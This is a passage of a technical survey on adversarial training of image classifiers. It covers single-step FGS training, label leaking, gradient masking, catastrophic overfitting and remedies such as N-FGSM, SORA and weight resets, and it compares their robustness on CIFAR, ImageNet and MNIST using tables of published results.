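In a further run, Network in Network was fine-tuned on fast gradient sign (FGS) images at a tenth of the original learning rate, and its robustness was measured with both FGS and DeepFool. The FGS measurement exaggerated the benefit of the training and missed a loss of robustness in the first extra epoch that DeepFool detected.

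These results don't directly contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who had reported a lower test error on MNIST after adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the set-ups differed significantly, because they had only fine-tuned their networks, while Goodfellow and colleagues had trained with a modified loss. That loss includes clean images and noise that changes with the model, whereas the fine-tuning used no clean images and kept the noise fixed.

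*Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for a convolutional network trained to sort voltage and current signals into 17 types, such as sags and harmonics. FGS fooled the network on 88% of the signals with a relative noise norm of 0.77. An adaptation of DeepFool fooled it on 98% with a norm of 0.005, which is about 24,000 times less noise energy.

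Tian and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on fixed sets of altered signals. Three epochs on signals with the small noise tripled the noise norm needed to fool it, as measured by the DeepFool-type attack, but training on FGS signals could lower that norm. They noted that their FGS epsilon was large, at 0.5 for signals with an amplitude of 1, and gave the same explanation, that the noise was excessive. Even with the small noise, however, accuracy on clean test signals fell from 98.5% to about 83% after ten epochs on a mixture of original and altered signals.

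### Single-step training on ImageNet

That evidence came from fixed images and oversized noise, so it leaves open whether proper adversarial training has the same problem. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tried proper adversarial training at a much larger scale in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained Inception v3 on ImageNet for about 150,000 steps, using 50 machines. After the first 10,000 steps, they replaced 16 of the 32 images in each mini-batch with adversarial versions made against the current network. The altered images had a weight of 0.3 in the loss. A network trained at one epsilon became robust only to that epsilon, so they drew a new epsilon between 0 and 16 brightness levels, out of 255, for each image.

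For most of the training they used a variant of FGS that aims at the label $y_{LL}$ that the network considers least likely:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \epsilon \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big).$$

They tested the resulting network with this one-step attack, an iterative version of it, and an iterative version of ordinary FGS. The iterative attacks moved each pixel by one brightness level per step, for 20 steps at the largest epsilon. The table gives the share of images the network classified correctly.

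| Attack | Training | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step, least likely label | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely label | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Iterative FGS | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
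| | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

The trained network was almost as accurate against the one-step attack as on clean images. Against the iterative attacks, it was hardly better than the ordinary network and sometimes slightly worse. The gap is even larger when noise energy is taken into account. One-step noise at an epsilon of 16 left the accuracy at 73.9%, while iterative noise at an epsilon of 2, with at most 1/64 of the energy before clipping, cut it to 29.1%.

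Accuracy on clean images fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. There was no measurable loss when four of the 32 images in each batch were altered, and a loss of about two percentage points when all 32 were. Altering more than half of the batch added almost no robustness. A deeper network lost slightly less clean accuracy, 0.6 points. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser. It can help a model that overfits a small dataset, but ImageNet models still made many errors on their own training images, so constraining them further could hurt accuracy more than it helped.

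They also tried training on iterative examples. This took far more computation and gave no benefit, and they speculated that much larger models might be necessary. Doubling the number of filters in every layer did bring accuracy under one-step attacks close to clean accuracy, but no network came close under iterative attacks.

They took some reassurance from how rarely the strongest attacks transferred between networks. At an epsilon of 16, FGS noise that fooled one ordinary network also fooled another in 47% to 59% of cases, compared with 9% to 15% for noise from the iterative least-likely attack. An attacker without access to the model would have to rely on such transfer, so the strongest attacks would often fail, and the adversarially trained network seemed to resist the one-step attacks that transferred well.

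### When the noise gives away the label

Kurakin and colleagues preferred the least likely label to ordinary FGS because FGS evidently did not work as an attack on a network trained with it. At an epsilon of 16, the network classified 87.0% of images attacked with FGS correctly, compared with 76.6% of clean images.

They called the cause label leaking. FGS uses the correct label to compute the noise, so the noise contains information about that label. For the linear classifier with weights $(3, -1)$, FGS moves every "yes" input by $(-\epsilon, +\epsilon)$ and every "no" input by $(+\epsilon, -\epsilon)$. A more flexible model that could detect the direction of the shift would be able to classify the input correctly from that alone. FGS noise for a deep network is less uniform, but still regular enough for the network to learn to recognise it.

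They define an example's label as leaked if the network classifies the example correctly when the attack uses the true label, but misclassifies it when the attack doesn't. The effect disappeared with attacks that didn't use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their noise is more varied.

A comparison after 90,000 training steps suggests how much of the apparent robustness came from the leak. The middle column gives accuracy on clean images, and the last column gives accuracy under FGS at an epsilon of 16.

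| Noise used in training | Clean | FGS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.8% | 36.7% |
| FGS, true label | 74.9% | 83.2% |
| FGS, label predicted by the network | 76.4% | 40.0% |
| One step towards a random label | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 76.3% | 72.2% |
| Random signs | 76.5% | 32.7% |

The two kinds of FGS training differ only in whether the noise is computed from the true label or the predicted label, and nearly all of the gain vanished with the predicted label. So most of the 83.2% probably reflects true labels leaking through the noise. FGS training with the true label also reduced clean accuracy the most.

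The leak was much smaller on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues tested the network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits, at an epsilon of 0.3. That is under 1%, so leaking explains little of that network's resistance to FGS. The recommended precaution is to compute the noise without using the true label, for example by using the model's predicted label instead. Tramèr and colleagues did this in their MNIST experiments, so leaking can't account for the wide gaps they found between direct and transferred attacks.

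### How training can spoil the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues explained those gaps through the training objective. FGS training evaluates the model at a single point near each input, the one that FGS picks. The model's weights determine both which point FGS picks and how the model classifies it. Training can therefore reach an equally low loss with a model that no noise within the limit can fool or with one whose gradient leads FGS to harmless points. A network with enough capacity can learn either solution, and nothing in the objective favours real robustness.

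The Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues trained shows signs of resisting the one-step attack while remaining easy to fool. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found, but on the trained network it reached only 7%. The cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative noise, which would be 1 if they had the same direction, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The trained network's gradient had a larger average norm than the ordinary network's (0.17 compared with 0.10), so it had not vanished. It pointed in the wrong direction because the loss curved sharply close to the image, like the ripple in the two-input example.

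If the misleading curvature is confined to the immediate surroundings of the image, a small random step should be enough to get past it. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea. It moves every pixel up or down at random by $\alpha$, computes the gradient at the new point $x'$, and takes an FGS step of size $\epsilon - \alpha$ from there:

$$x' = x + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(z), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha) \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} J(\theta, x', y)\big),$$

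where $z$ is random noise from a normal distribution. On ImageNet they used the least likely label in the second step as well. The table gives error rates at an epsilon of 16/256, with $\alpha$ equal to half of epsilon. The transfer column shows the most harmful one-step noise from any of the other networks they tried.

| Network | One step | Transfer | Random step first | Two gradient steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
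| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The trained Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of clean images, and the direct attack seems to raise that error very little. Noise computed on another network raises it more, which is evidence against the trained network being safe from an attacker without access to it. When the direct attack is preceded by a random step, it more than doubles the error with about half as much noise energy. The energy is lower because, when $\alpha$ is half of epsilon, the two steps cancel for about half of the pixels, and the other pixels move by the full epsilon.

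On the adversarially trained Inception v3, a random step followed by a gradient step did even more harm than two gradient steps, so the gradient at the image was a worse first step than a random direction. Noise computed on this network was also weaker against ordinary networks. It fooled Inception v4 on 31.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for noise from the ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore made the noise itself less harmful, rather than just teaching the network to cope with a particular kind of noise.

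The random step also made the attack more effective against FGS-trained networks on MNIST. It raised the error of the three-layer convolutional network without input dropout from 4.3% to 40.6%. Training with the random step did not solve the problem. One MNIST network trained this way reached over 90% accuracy against the randomised attack but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes part of the training noise from other, fixed networks. The model can't weaken that noise by changing its own gradient. For Inception ResNet v2, this method lowered the error under the worst transferred attack from 34.5% to 27.0%, while the clean error rose from 19.8% to 20.2%. The one-step attack also became somewhat more effective again, a sign of less gradient masking. Attackers with full access could still fool these networks easily with iterative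 noise.

### FGS-trained networks under PGD

Mądry and colleagues compared ordinary, FGS and PGD training on networks of increasing size, at an epsilon of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. The FGS-trained networks overfitted the FGS examples, did poorly on clean images and showed no robustness to PGD. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to label leaking. They expected FGS to be a reasonable choice for training at smaller epsilons, where the loss is often close enough to linear that FGS and PGD find similar noise. Later researchers found that networks can suddenly lose their robustness to PGD during training, which is called catastrophic overfitting.

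PGD training did work, provided the network was large enough. The very small networks learned to give every image the same label, although they could classify clean images well after ordinary training. But even on the large PGD-trained networks, FGS overstated robustness:

| PGD-trained network | Clean | FGS | Strongest PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, epsilon 0.3 | 98.8% | 95.6% | 89.3% |
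| CIFAR-10, epsilon 8/255 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

On MNIST, the strongest test ran 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points per digit and kept the worst result. A single run of 40 steps would have given an accuracy of 93.2%.

Some accuracies reported under FGS are clearly impossible. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% at an epsilon of 0.7, which is more than enough to turn every image into the same grey square.

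Resistance to PGD also holds only for the kind of change the test allows. Tramèr and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by 20 degrees, which by itself left the PGD-trained network's accuracy above 95%. When they ran an iterative attack on the rotated digits, the network's accuracy fell to 65%. Flipping five random pixels as well brought it below 50%.

### What makes a noise-energy figure trustworthy

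Simple consistency checks would have revealed several of these failures. More steps or a larger epsilon should not make an attack weaker. A direct attack should do at least as much damage as one that can't use the model's gradient. With unlimited noise, an attack should fool the model on every input. The single-step results on ImageNet fail the first two checks, since accuracy stayed flat as epsilon rose from 2 to 16 and transferred noise did more harm than direct noise.

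Researchers still use these checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) varies the number of PGD steps from 1 to 200 and epsilon from 2/255 to 64/255, and compares attacks with and without access to the gradient. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a widely used 2019 checklist. Under that checklist, evaluators should adapt the attack to the defence, try several kinds of attack, and check that each has run long enough to converge.

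AutoAttack combines much of this advice into a fixed procedure. It consists of two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and one that uses no gradients. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of RobustBench, the reference ranking of robust models. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's creators ran it on more than 50 defended models and measured lower robust accuracy than published for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points. Gradient masking can also occur without single-step training. *Auto-ART* cites evidence of it in TRADES, a well-established robust training method, with certain batch sizes and learning rates.

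AutoAttack measures accuracy at a chosen epsilon, so it doesn't directly give the smallest noise that fools a model. Finding that noise requires attacks that minimise it, and these vary greatly in quality. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest noise that any of them found, with 100% meaning a match on every image.

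| Attack on CIFAR-10 networks | Norm | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best attack | Maximum | 97.6% |
| FGS | Maximum | 62.9% |
| Best attack | L2 | 92.9% |
| DeepFool | L2 | 40.6% |
| One step along the gradient | L2 | 37.9% |

FGS did poorly even with a separate search for the best epsilon on each image. DeepFool's low score also matters for the fine-tuning experiments, because the distances it gave were upper bounds, and the gap between them and the minimum may have changed with training. The reported doubling of noise energy and losses after FGS training are therefore less certain than they looked in 2016.

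Even the choice of software can change the result. Cinà and colleagues found that one attack scored 90.9% in its original code but about 26% in another library, because that library restarted the attack five times and used up its allowed passes too early. Default settings can also make a model look more robust than it is. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) re-tested 12 robust models with an attack whose loss function and step sizes they tuned automatically. It fooled the models with less noise than earlier attacks had needed.

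Scionis and colleagues recently combined attacks to address these problems. They used the same kind of score, measured against all the attacks in their own pool. On the five ImageNet models held back for testing, AutoAttack scored between 93.7% and 96.8% in the L2 norm when they ran it at many noise limits. Their largest combination scored between 98.4% and 99.6%.

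## Why does single-step training sometimes collapse, and what does it achieve now?

Mądry and colleagues' FGS-trained networks had no robustness to PGD, and for years researchers dismissed single-step training as ineffective. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, found that a small change could make it work. Their attack starts from a random point within the limit instead of from the image, takes one step of size $\alpha$, and cuts off any change larger than $\epsilon$:

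$$\delta_0 \sim \text{Uniform}(-\epsilon, \epsilon), \qquad \delta = \operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta_0 + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x + \delta_0, y))\big).$$

A CIFAR-10 network trained on this noise reached 45% robust accuracy against PGD after six minutes on one graphics card. Epsilon was 8/255, which limits the noise energy to 3.0, and the attack took 50 steps from each of ten random starts. With the same speed-ups (half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls), training with seven-step PGD took 17 minutes to reach the same accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' original code took 83 hours on the same hardware.

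The result depends heavily on where the attack starts and how far it steps:

| Training noise | Step | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step from the image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step from a random start | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step from a random start | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step from a random start | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | – | 82.5% | 50.7% |

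A step of 16/255 is twice epsilon, so after clipping every pixel ends up exactly epsilon above or below its original value, as in plain FGS. Both failed runs used only noise of this kind. Wong and colleagues suggested that the training examples must cover the whole range of allowed changes, including the small ones. Tramèr and colleagues' random start fits this explanation, because it changes each pixel by either zero or epsilon and gave little protection against PGD. If the random start doesn't affect the signs of the gradient, the noise in the best single-step run has on average only 79% of the energy of plain FGS noise, so weak noise doesn't explain the failures. The start doesn't have to be random, since starting from the previous batch's noise gave 42.4% accuracy under the same PGD test.

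On MNIST, Wong and colleagues ruled out the possibility that PGD was too weak to fool the network. They used an exact solver to check a small network against every possible perturbation at an epsilon of 0.1. The solver proved 96.8% of test digits safe after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

In the failed CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy under PGD suddenly dropped to zero, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. The learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs also affect whether it happens. In the first failed setting, stopping the run as soon as PGD accuracy dropped on a small batch of training images produced a network with 38.9% robust accuracy, though its clean accuracy was only 71.1%.

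### The collapse, batch by batch

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, ran plain FGS training three times on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and an epsilon of 8/255. Each run collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. Within one epoch, accuracy on validation images under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network remained robust to FGS.

To see what happens inside that epoch, Pan saved the weights $w$ every 100 batches, together with a running average $\bar w$ that moves slightly towards them after each batch:

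$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w.$$

Two consecutive checkpoints captured most of the collapse:

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between FGS and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The network with averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44–46% under ten-step PGD throughout.

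In the 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy fell, the cosine between the two attack directions dropped from 0.79 to 0.32. About 16% of the images that had resisted PGD lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did, and these were mostly images that the network had classified by a narrow margin. Most of the remaining fall in robust accuracy took about 75 batches. Afterwards, weak attacks badly overstated the network's robustness. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% even as ten-step PGD fooled the network.

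Pan concludes that FGS no longer has any effect by this point, so the network is effectively training on clean images. That would explain why clean accuracy rises, but Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) show in *SORA* that this explanation is incomplete. They trained a similar network with plain FGS on several datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and PathMNIST (medical images).

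| Images | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, FGS training | Under FGS, FGS training | Under AutoAttack, FGS training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 83.8% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.9% | 56.0% | 63.9% | 0.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 61.8% | 36.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |
| PathMNIST | 88.2% | 36.5% | 80.8% | 0.4% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the collapsed networks classified 88% of attacked images correctly but only 37% of clean ones. If the noise had no effect, the two figures would be equal. Even an ordinary network classifies only 62% of clean images correctly, so the collapsed networks must be getting much of their information about the label from the noise, as in the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described.

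The collapsed networks also fit the particular size of the training noise, which Teymourian and colleagues call epsilon overfitting. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 38.2% under FGS at an epsilon of 3/255 (noise energy 0.43) and 91.3% at 5/255 (noise energy 1.18), so the weaker noise fooled it far more often. Under PGD at 3/255, its accuracy was 0.2%.

### Drift, misaligned gradients or a hidden trigger

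Pan argues that the training loss barely distinguishes robust weights from collapsed ones. To test this, he moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones,

$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha (w - \bar w), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and computed new FGS noise at each point. He did this for twelve pairs of checkpoints around the collapse. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line. On the lines that ended at collapsed weights, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value. If the loss is nearly flat in this direction, gradient descent has almost no reason to undo a movement along it, and the randomness of the batches can gradually carry the weights away.

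A change of 7.5% may be less trivial than it sounds, because the training softens its labels. It aims for a probability of roughly 0.6 on the correct label, instead of 1, and spreads the rest over the other nine. The loss therefore stays above about 1.4 even for a perfect network, while uniform guessing gives a loss of 2.3. If Pan measured the loss with these softened labels, a 7.5% change at a loss of 1.8 would cover about a sixth of the range between uniform guessing and a perfect network.

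The robustness of the averaged weights is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Pan argues that random drift largely cancels in the average. But the weights from the last 100 batches make up only 5% of that average, so it would have stayed robust for a while after the collapse in any case. Longer runs provide better evidence. In 7 of 11 collapses on CIFAR-10, the average stayed robust until training ended, well beyond the few epochs that this delay could explain. In plain FGS training, however, Pan found that the drift has a persistent bias that eventually shifts the average too. Since his batch-by-batch measurements come from plain FGS training, random drift can't fully explain them.

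Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) had earlier attributed the collapse to input gradients that change direction within a distance of epsilon. Tramèr and colleagues had found this kind of sharp curvature close to the images. The timing of the collapse supports this explanation. Teymourian and colleagues tracked the cosine between the gradients at the start and end of the FGS step, and it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGS and PGD visibly separated. Pan's cosine also fell before robust accuracy did. The explanation is compatible with weight drift, which is a proposed reason why training allows this curvature around the images.

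Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. The researchers argue that the FGS noise itself contains a weak pattern for each class, and that the network develops a separate pathway that recognises it.

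For their main evidence, they kept a running average of the noise for each class and added a loss term that rewards differences between the noise and that average. The term prevented collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a random start at an epsilon of 16/255, and raised its final accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.0% to 14.8%. They also found that collapsed networks had some weights far from their layer's average. Penalizing these outliers also prevented collapse, with a final accuracy of 15.7% under AutoAttack.

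These results show that the two penalties help, but many penalties unrelated to triggers also prevent the collapse. Zhao and colleagues also found that the noise from different classes was easy to tell apart before the collapse and overlapped almost completely afterwards, which is the opposite of what one might expect from a class-specific trigger. They reply that the trigger is only a small part of the noise. The Tiny-ImageNet result is stronger support for their general idea, since it is hard to explain unless the network predicts labels from the noise.

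An experimenter could test the trigger explanation directly by averaging a collapsed network's noise over one class and adding it to images from another. If the noise contains a trigger, the network should tend to classify these images as the class the noise came from. Explanations based on random drift or curvature don't predict this.

One could test whether the drift is random by restarting training many times from the same checkpoint, while the model is still robust, with the batches in a different order each time. Random drift should make the runs leave the robust region at different times and in different directions, whereas a shortcut that lowers the loss should move them in the same direction. Pan's three runs all collapsed within a few epochs of each other, which hints that the drift is systematic.

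One of Pan's experiments bears on the separate pathway. In a collapsed network, he reset the blocks of weights that had changed most, giving them their values from before the collapse. Accuracy under ten-step PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, so the damage seems to be spread widely through the network. But Zhao and colleagues' outliers are individual weights, so restoring only those would be a fairer test of their account.

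### More noise and straighter gradients

A random start often isn't enough to prevent the collapse. In Teymourian and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, networks trained with a random start had 0.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD. N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a wider random start and no longer clips the result to $\epsilon$. In its usual setting, the start ranges from $-2\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$ and the step has size $\epsilon$. If the start and the gradient signs are independent, the noise has on average 7/3 the energy of plain FGS noise. The change adds no computation, and it raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 to 21.8%.

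The same N-FGSM settings don't work well on every dataset. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM reached only 18.8% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Halving the step size raised this to 37.1%, but the same change on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 48.7% to 39.8%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy attacks the curvature directly. It adds a penalty that grows as the gradients at the image and at a nearby random point turn away from each other:

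$$\lambda\big(1 - \cos(\nabla_x J(x),\, \nabla_x J(x + \eta))\big).$$

With the penalty, training must differentiate through the gradient, which takes a lot of computation. The penalty also doesn't always work. Teymourian and colleagues tried five penalty strengths on PathMNIST, and none gave more than 8.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD.

### Changing the loss

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, left the attack alone and changed the loss instead. Let $f(x)$ be the network's scores before the softmax, and $\Delta f = f(x + \delta) - f(x)$ the change that the noise causes in them. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores with limited curvature, so

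$$J(f(x+\delta)) \le J(f(x)) + \Delta f^\top \nabla_f J(f(x)) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|\Delta f\|_2^2.$$

The training loss is the right-hand side of the bound, which contains the clean loss, an estimate of how much the noise raises the loss, and a penalty on any change in the scores. The bound is fairly loose. For example, if two labels have scores of 1 and −1 and the noise moves both to zero, the true adversarial loss is 0.69 and the bound is 0.87.

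The last term matters for the collapse. The ordinary adversarial loss rewards a network for using the noise to find the right label, but the bound penalises a large change in the scores even when the change helps. On CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8/255, the bound improved most methods under AutoAttack at some cost in clean accuracy:

| Training noise | Clean, usual loss | Clean, bound | AutoAttack, usual loss | AutoAttack, bound |
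| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-FGSM | 81.2% | 80.8% | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| FGS with gradient alignment | 82.9% | 79.8% | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.5% | 80.2% | 48.3% | 49.9% |
| FGS with a random start | 84.3% | 71.1% | 43.3% | 38.5% |

For N-FGSM, training time rose from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. According to You and Lee, a plain random start did poorly because it produced poor training examples, so the bound smoothed the loss in the wrong places.

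### Adapting the step

SORA, Teymourian and colleagues' method, changes the step size as the loss becomes more or less curved. Let $g$ be the gradient at the start of the step, $p$ its sign, and $g'$ the gradient at the end. Along the direction $p$, the slope of the loss is $\|g\|_1$ at the start and $p^\top g'$ at the end. If the slope changes at a constant rate, the loss peaks where the slope reaches zero, after a step of

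$$\frac{\alpha}{1 - v}, \qquad v = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

SORA replaces the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and uses the result, capped at $2\epsilon$, as the maximum step size. For each input value, it then draws a separate step size between zero and this maximum. At an epsilon of 8/255, the maximum stays at $2\epsilon$ as long as $v$ is above about 0.68. If the slope at the end of the step has fallen to zero, the maximum drops to about 5/255.

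Training already computes almost everything SORA needs, because the backward pass that updates the weights can continue to the input and supply $g'$. SORA uses a running average of $v$ from earlier batches, so it needs no extra passes. This assumes that curvature changes slowly and is similar from one batch to the next.

On CIFAR-10, SORA's step size stayed at its maximum almost throughout training, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was no better than N-FGSM's (43.8% against 44.0%). SORA does better than N-FGSM on data where the curvature varies more. With the same settings, it reached 35.5% under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.6% and N-FGSM 15.5%, and SORA's clean accuracy was almost eight points higher.

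### Resetting the weights

Pan's remedy follows from the drift account. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy has fallen more than eight percentage points below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with their running average. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first abnormal epoch of every collapse it fell at least 9.6 points below. With a threshold of ten points, one run reset an epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and ended with 7.9% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of 50.6%.

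The reset doesn't prevent collapse in plain FGS training, whose average also drifts. Pan therefore combined the reset with penalties on the difference between clean and adversarial scores, including the squared difference that appears in You and Lee's bound. On CIFAR-10, none of the four runs with the reset collapsed, while two of the four without it did, and those two had about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

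The four successful runs are weaker evidence for the reset than they seem, because it fired in only one of them. One run that had collapsed before the reset was added survived afterwards even though the reset never fired, perhaps because small changes to the program alter the random numbers and therefore the outcome. Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The check also misses some collapses. One network kept 59% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the validation images while its accuracy under 50-step PGD on the test images fell to 25.6%.

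### Single-step against multi-step training

Comparisons between methods are often unfair because researchers use different networks and training schedules. Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods in *FastAT Benchmark*, using the same networks and settings and no extra data. They kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images, so a run that collapses late can still score well. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8/255, along with Pan's later result under the same protocol.

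| Training method | Clean | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain FGS | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% | 33 |
| FGS, random start | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.8% | 32 |
| FGS, gradient alignment | 79.4% | 52.9% | 48.0% | 94 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 54.6% | 50.1% | 49 |
| Pan, penalties and reset | 79.7% | 54.6% | 50.5% | 63 |
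| Multi-step PGD | 85.4% | 46.3% | 44.3% | 116 |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 |

LIET removes information about the label from training, and NuAT penalises differences between the clean and adversarial scores across a whole batch. Under AutoAttack, both come within half a point of the best multi-step result in less than half the time. Pan's method matches that result in a little over half the time, but its clean accuracy is almost three points lower.

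Many single-step methods beat multi-step PGD trained without weight averaging, but the comparison is unfair because the single-step methods use averaging. The ranking also depends on the attack. LIET is almost two points ahead of the best multi-step network under 50-step PGD but half a point behind it under AutoAttack.

Some of the best methods on CIFAR-10 fall behind on harder images. On CIFAR-100, NuAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was only 14.4%, while LIET reached 26.6%, Pan's method 27.2% and multi-step training with averaged weights 26.9%. LIET's clean accuracy was lower, however, at 50.5% compared with 57.6% for the multi-step network. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET reached 19.9% under AutoAttack, Pan's method 20.5% and multi-step training 19.8%. LIET took 3.2 hours to train and the multi-step network 7.9, while gradient alignment took ten hours and reached only 17.9%.

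Pan has the best single-step results on all three datasets in this comparison, but the margins are small. He helped create both the benchmark and LIET, and he tuned the strength of his penalties separately for each dataset. The reset never fired on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so the gains there come from the penalties.

Multi-step training has a much larger lead on PathMNIST. In Teymourian and colleagues' experiments, ten-step PGD training reached 50.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, 15 points more than SORA, but its clean accuracy was 77.6%, compared with SORA's 84.9%. Training with two PGD steps is a strong alternative. It reached 40.8% under AutoAttack and 83.5% clean accuracy, and takes three forward and three backward passes per batch, compared with SORA's two of each.

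## Does adversarial training lower the error on unseen test data?

The robust CIFAR-10 networks in these comparisons misclassify roughly 15% to 30% of clean images, two to four times the error of an ordinary network. In the first experiments on adversarial training, however, the method lowered the clean test error, and several researchers recommended it mainly for that reason. Some of their gains are still convincing. Others came from small datasets and lightly regularised networks, where random noise or dropout could have produced much of the same improvement.

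### Results on MNIST

The MNIST test set has 10,000 digits, so a change of 0.1 percentage points is ten digits. The table gives the clean test errors.

| Experiment | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Fewer errors | Adversarial runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Szegedy and colleagues, 100 units per layer | 1.6% | below 1.2% | about 40 | not given |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, maxout, 240 units | 0.94% | 0.84% | 10 | not given |
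| Goodfellow and colleagues, maxout, 1,600 units | 1.14% | 0.782% | 36 | 5 |
| Nøkland, logistic, 800 units | 1.60% | 1.00% | 60 | 5 |
| Nøkland, tanh, 800 units | 1.49% | 1.01% | 48 | 5 |
| Nøkland, rectified linear, 800 units | 1.40% | 0.78% | 62 | 5 |
| Shaham and colleagues, convolutional | 0.91% | 0.67% | 24 | not given |
| Miyato and colleagues, rectified linear | 1.11% | 0.788% | 32 | 10 |

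Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples from their slow search, continually replaced a random part of it, and mixed the pool into the training data. Their baseline, with 1.6% test error, was regularized only by weight decay. Carefully applied dropout lowered the error of a network of the same size to about 1.3%, and adversarial training beat that by only about ten test digits. They saw no gain from adversarial training unless they made separate adversarial examples for the output of every layer and used them to train the layers above, a step that most later work dropped. Examples for the higher layers seemed to help much more than altered images did. Szegedy and colleagues called these results preliminary.

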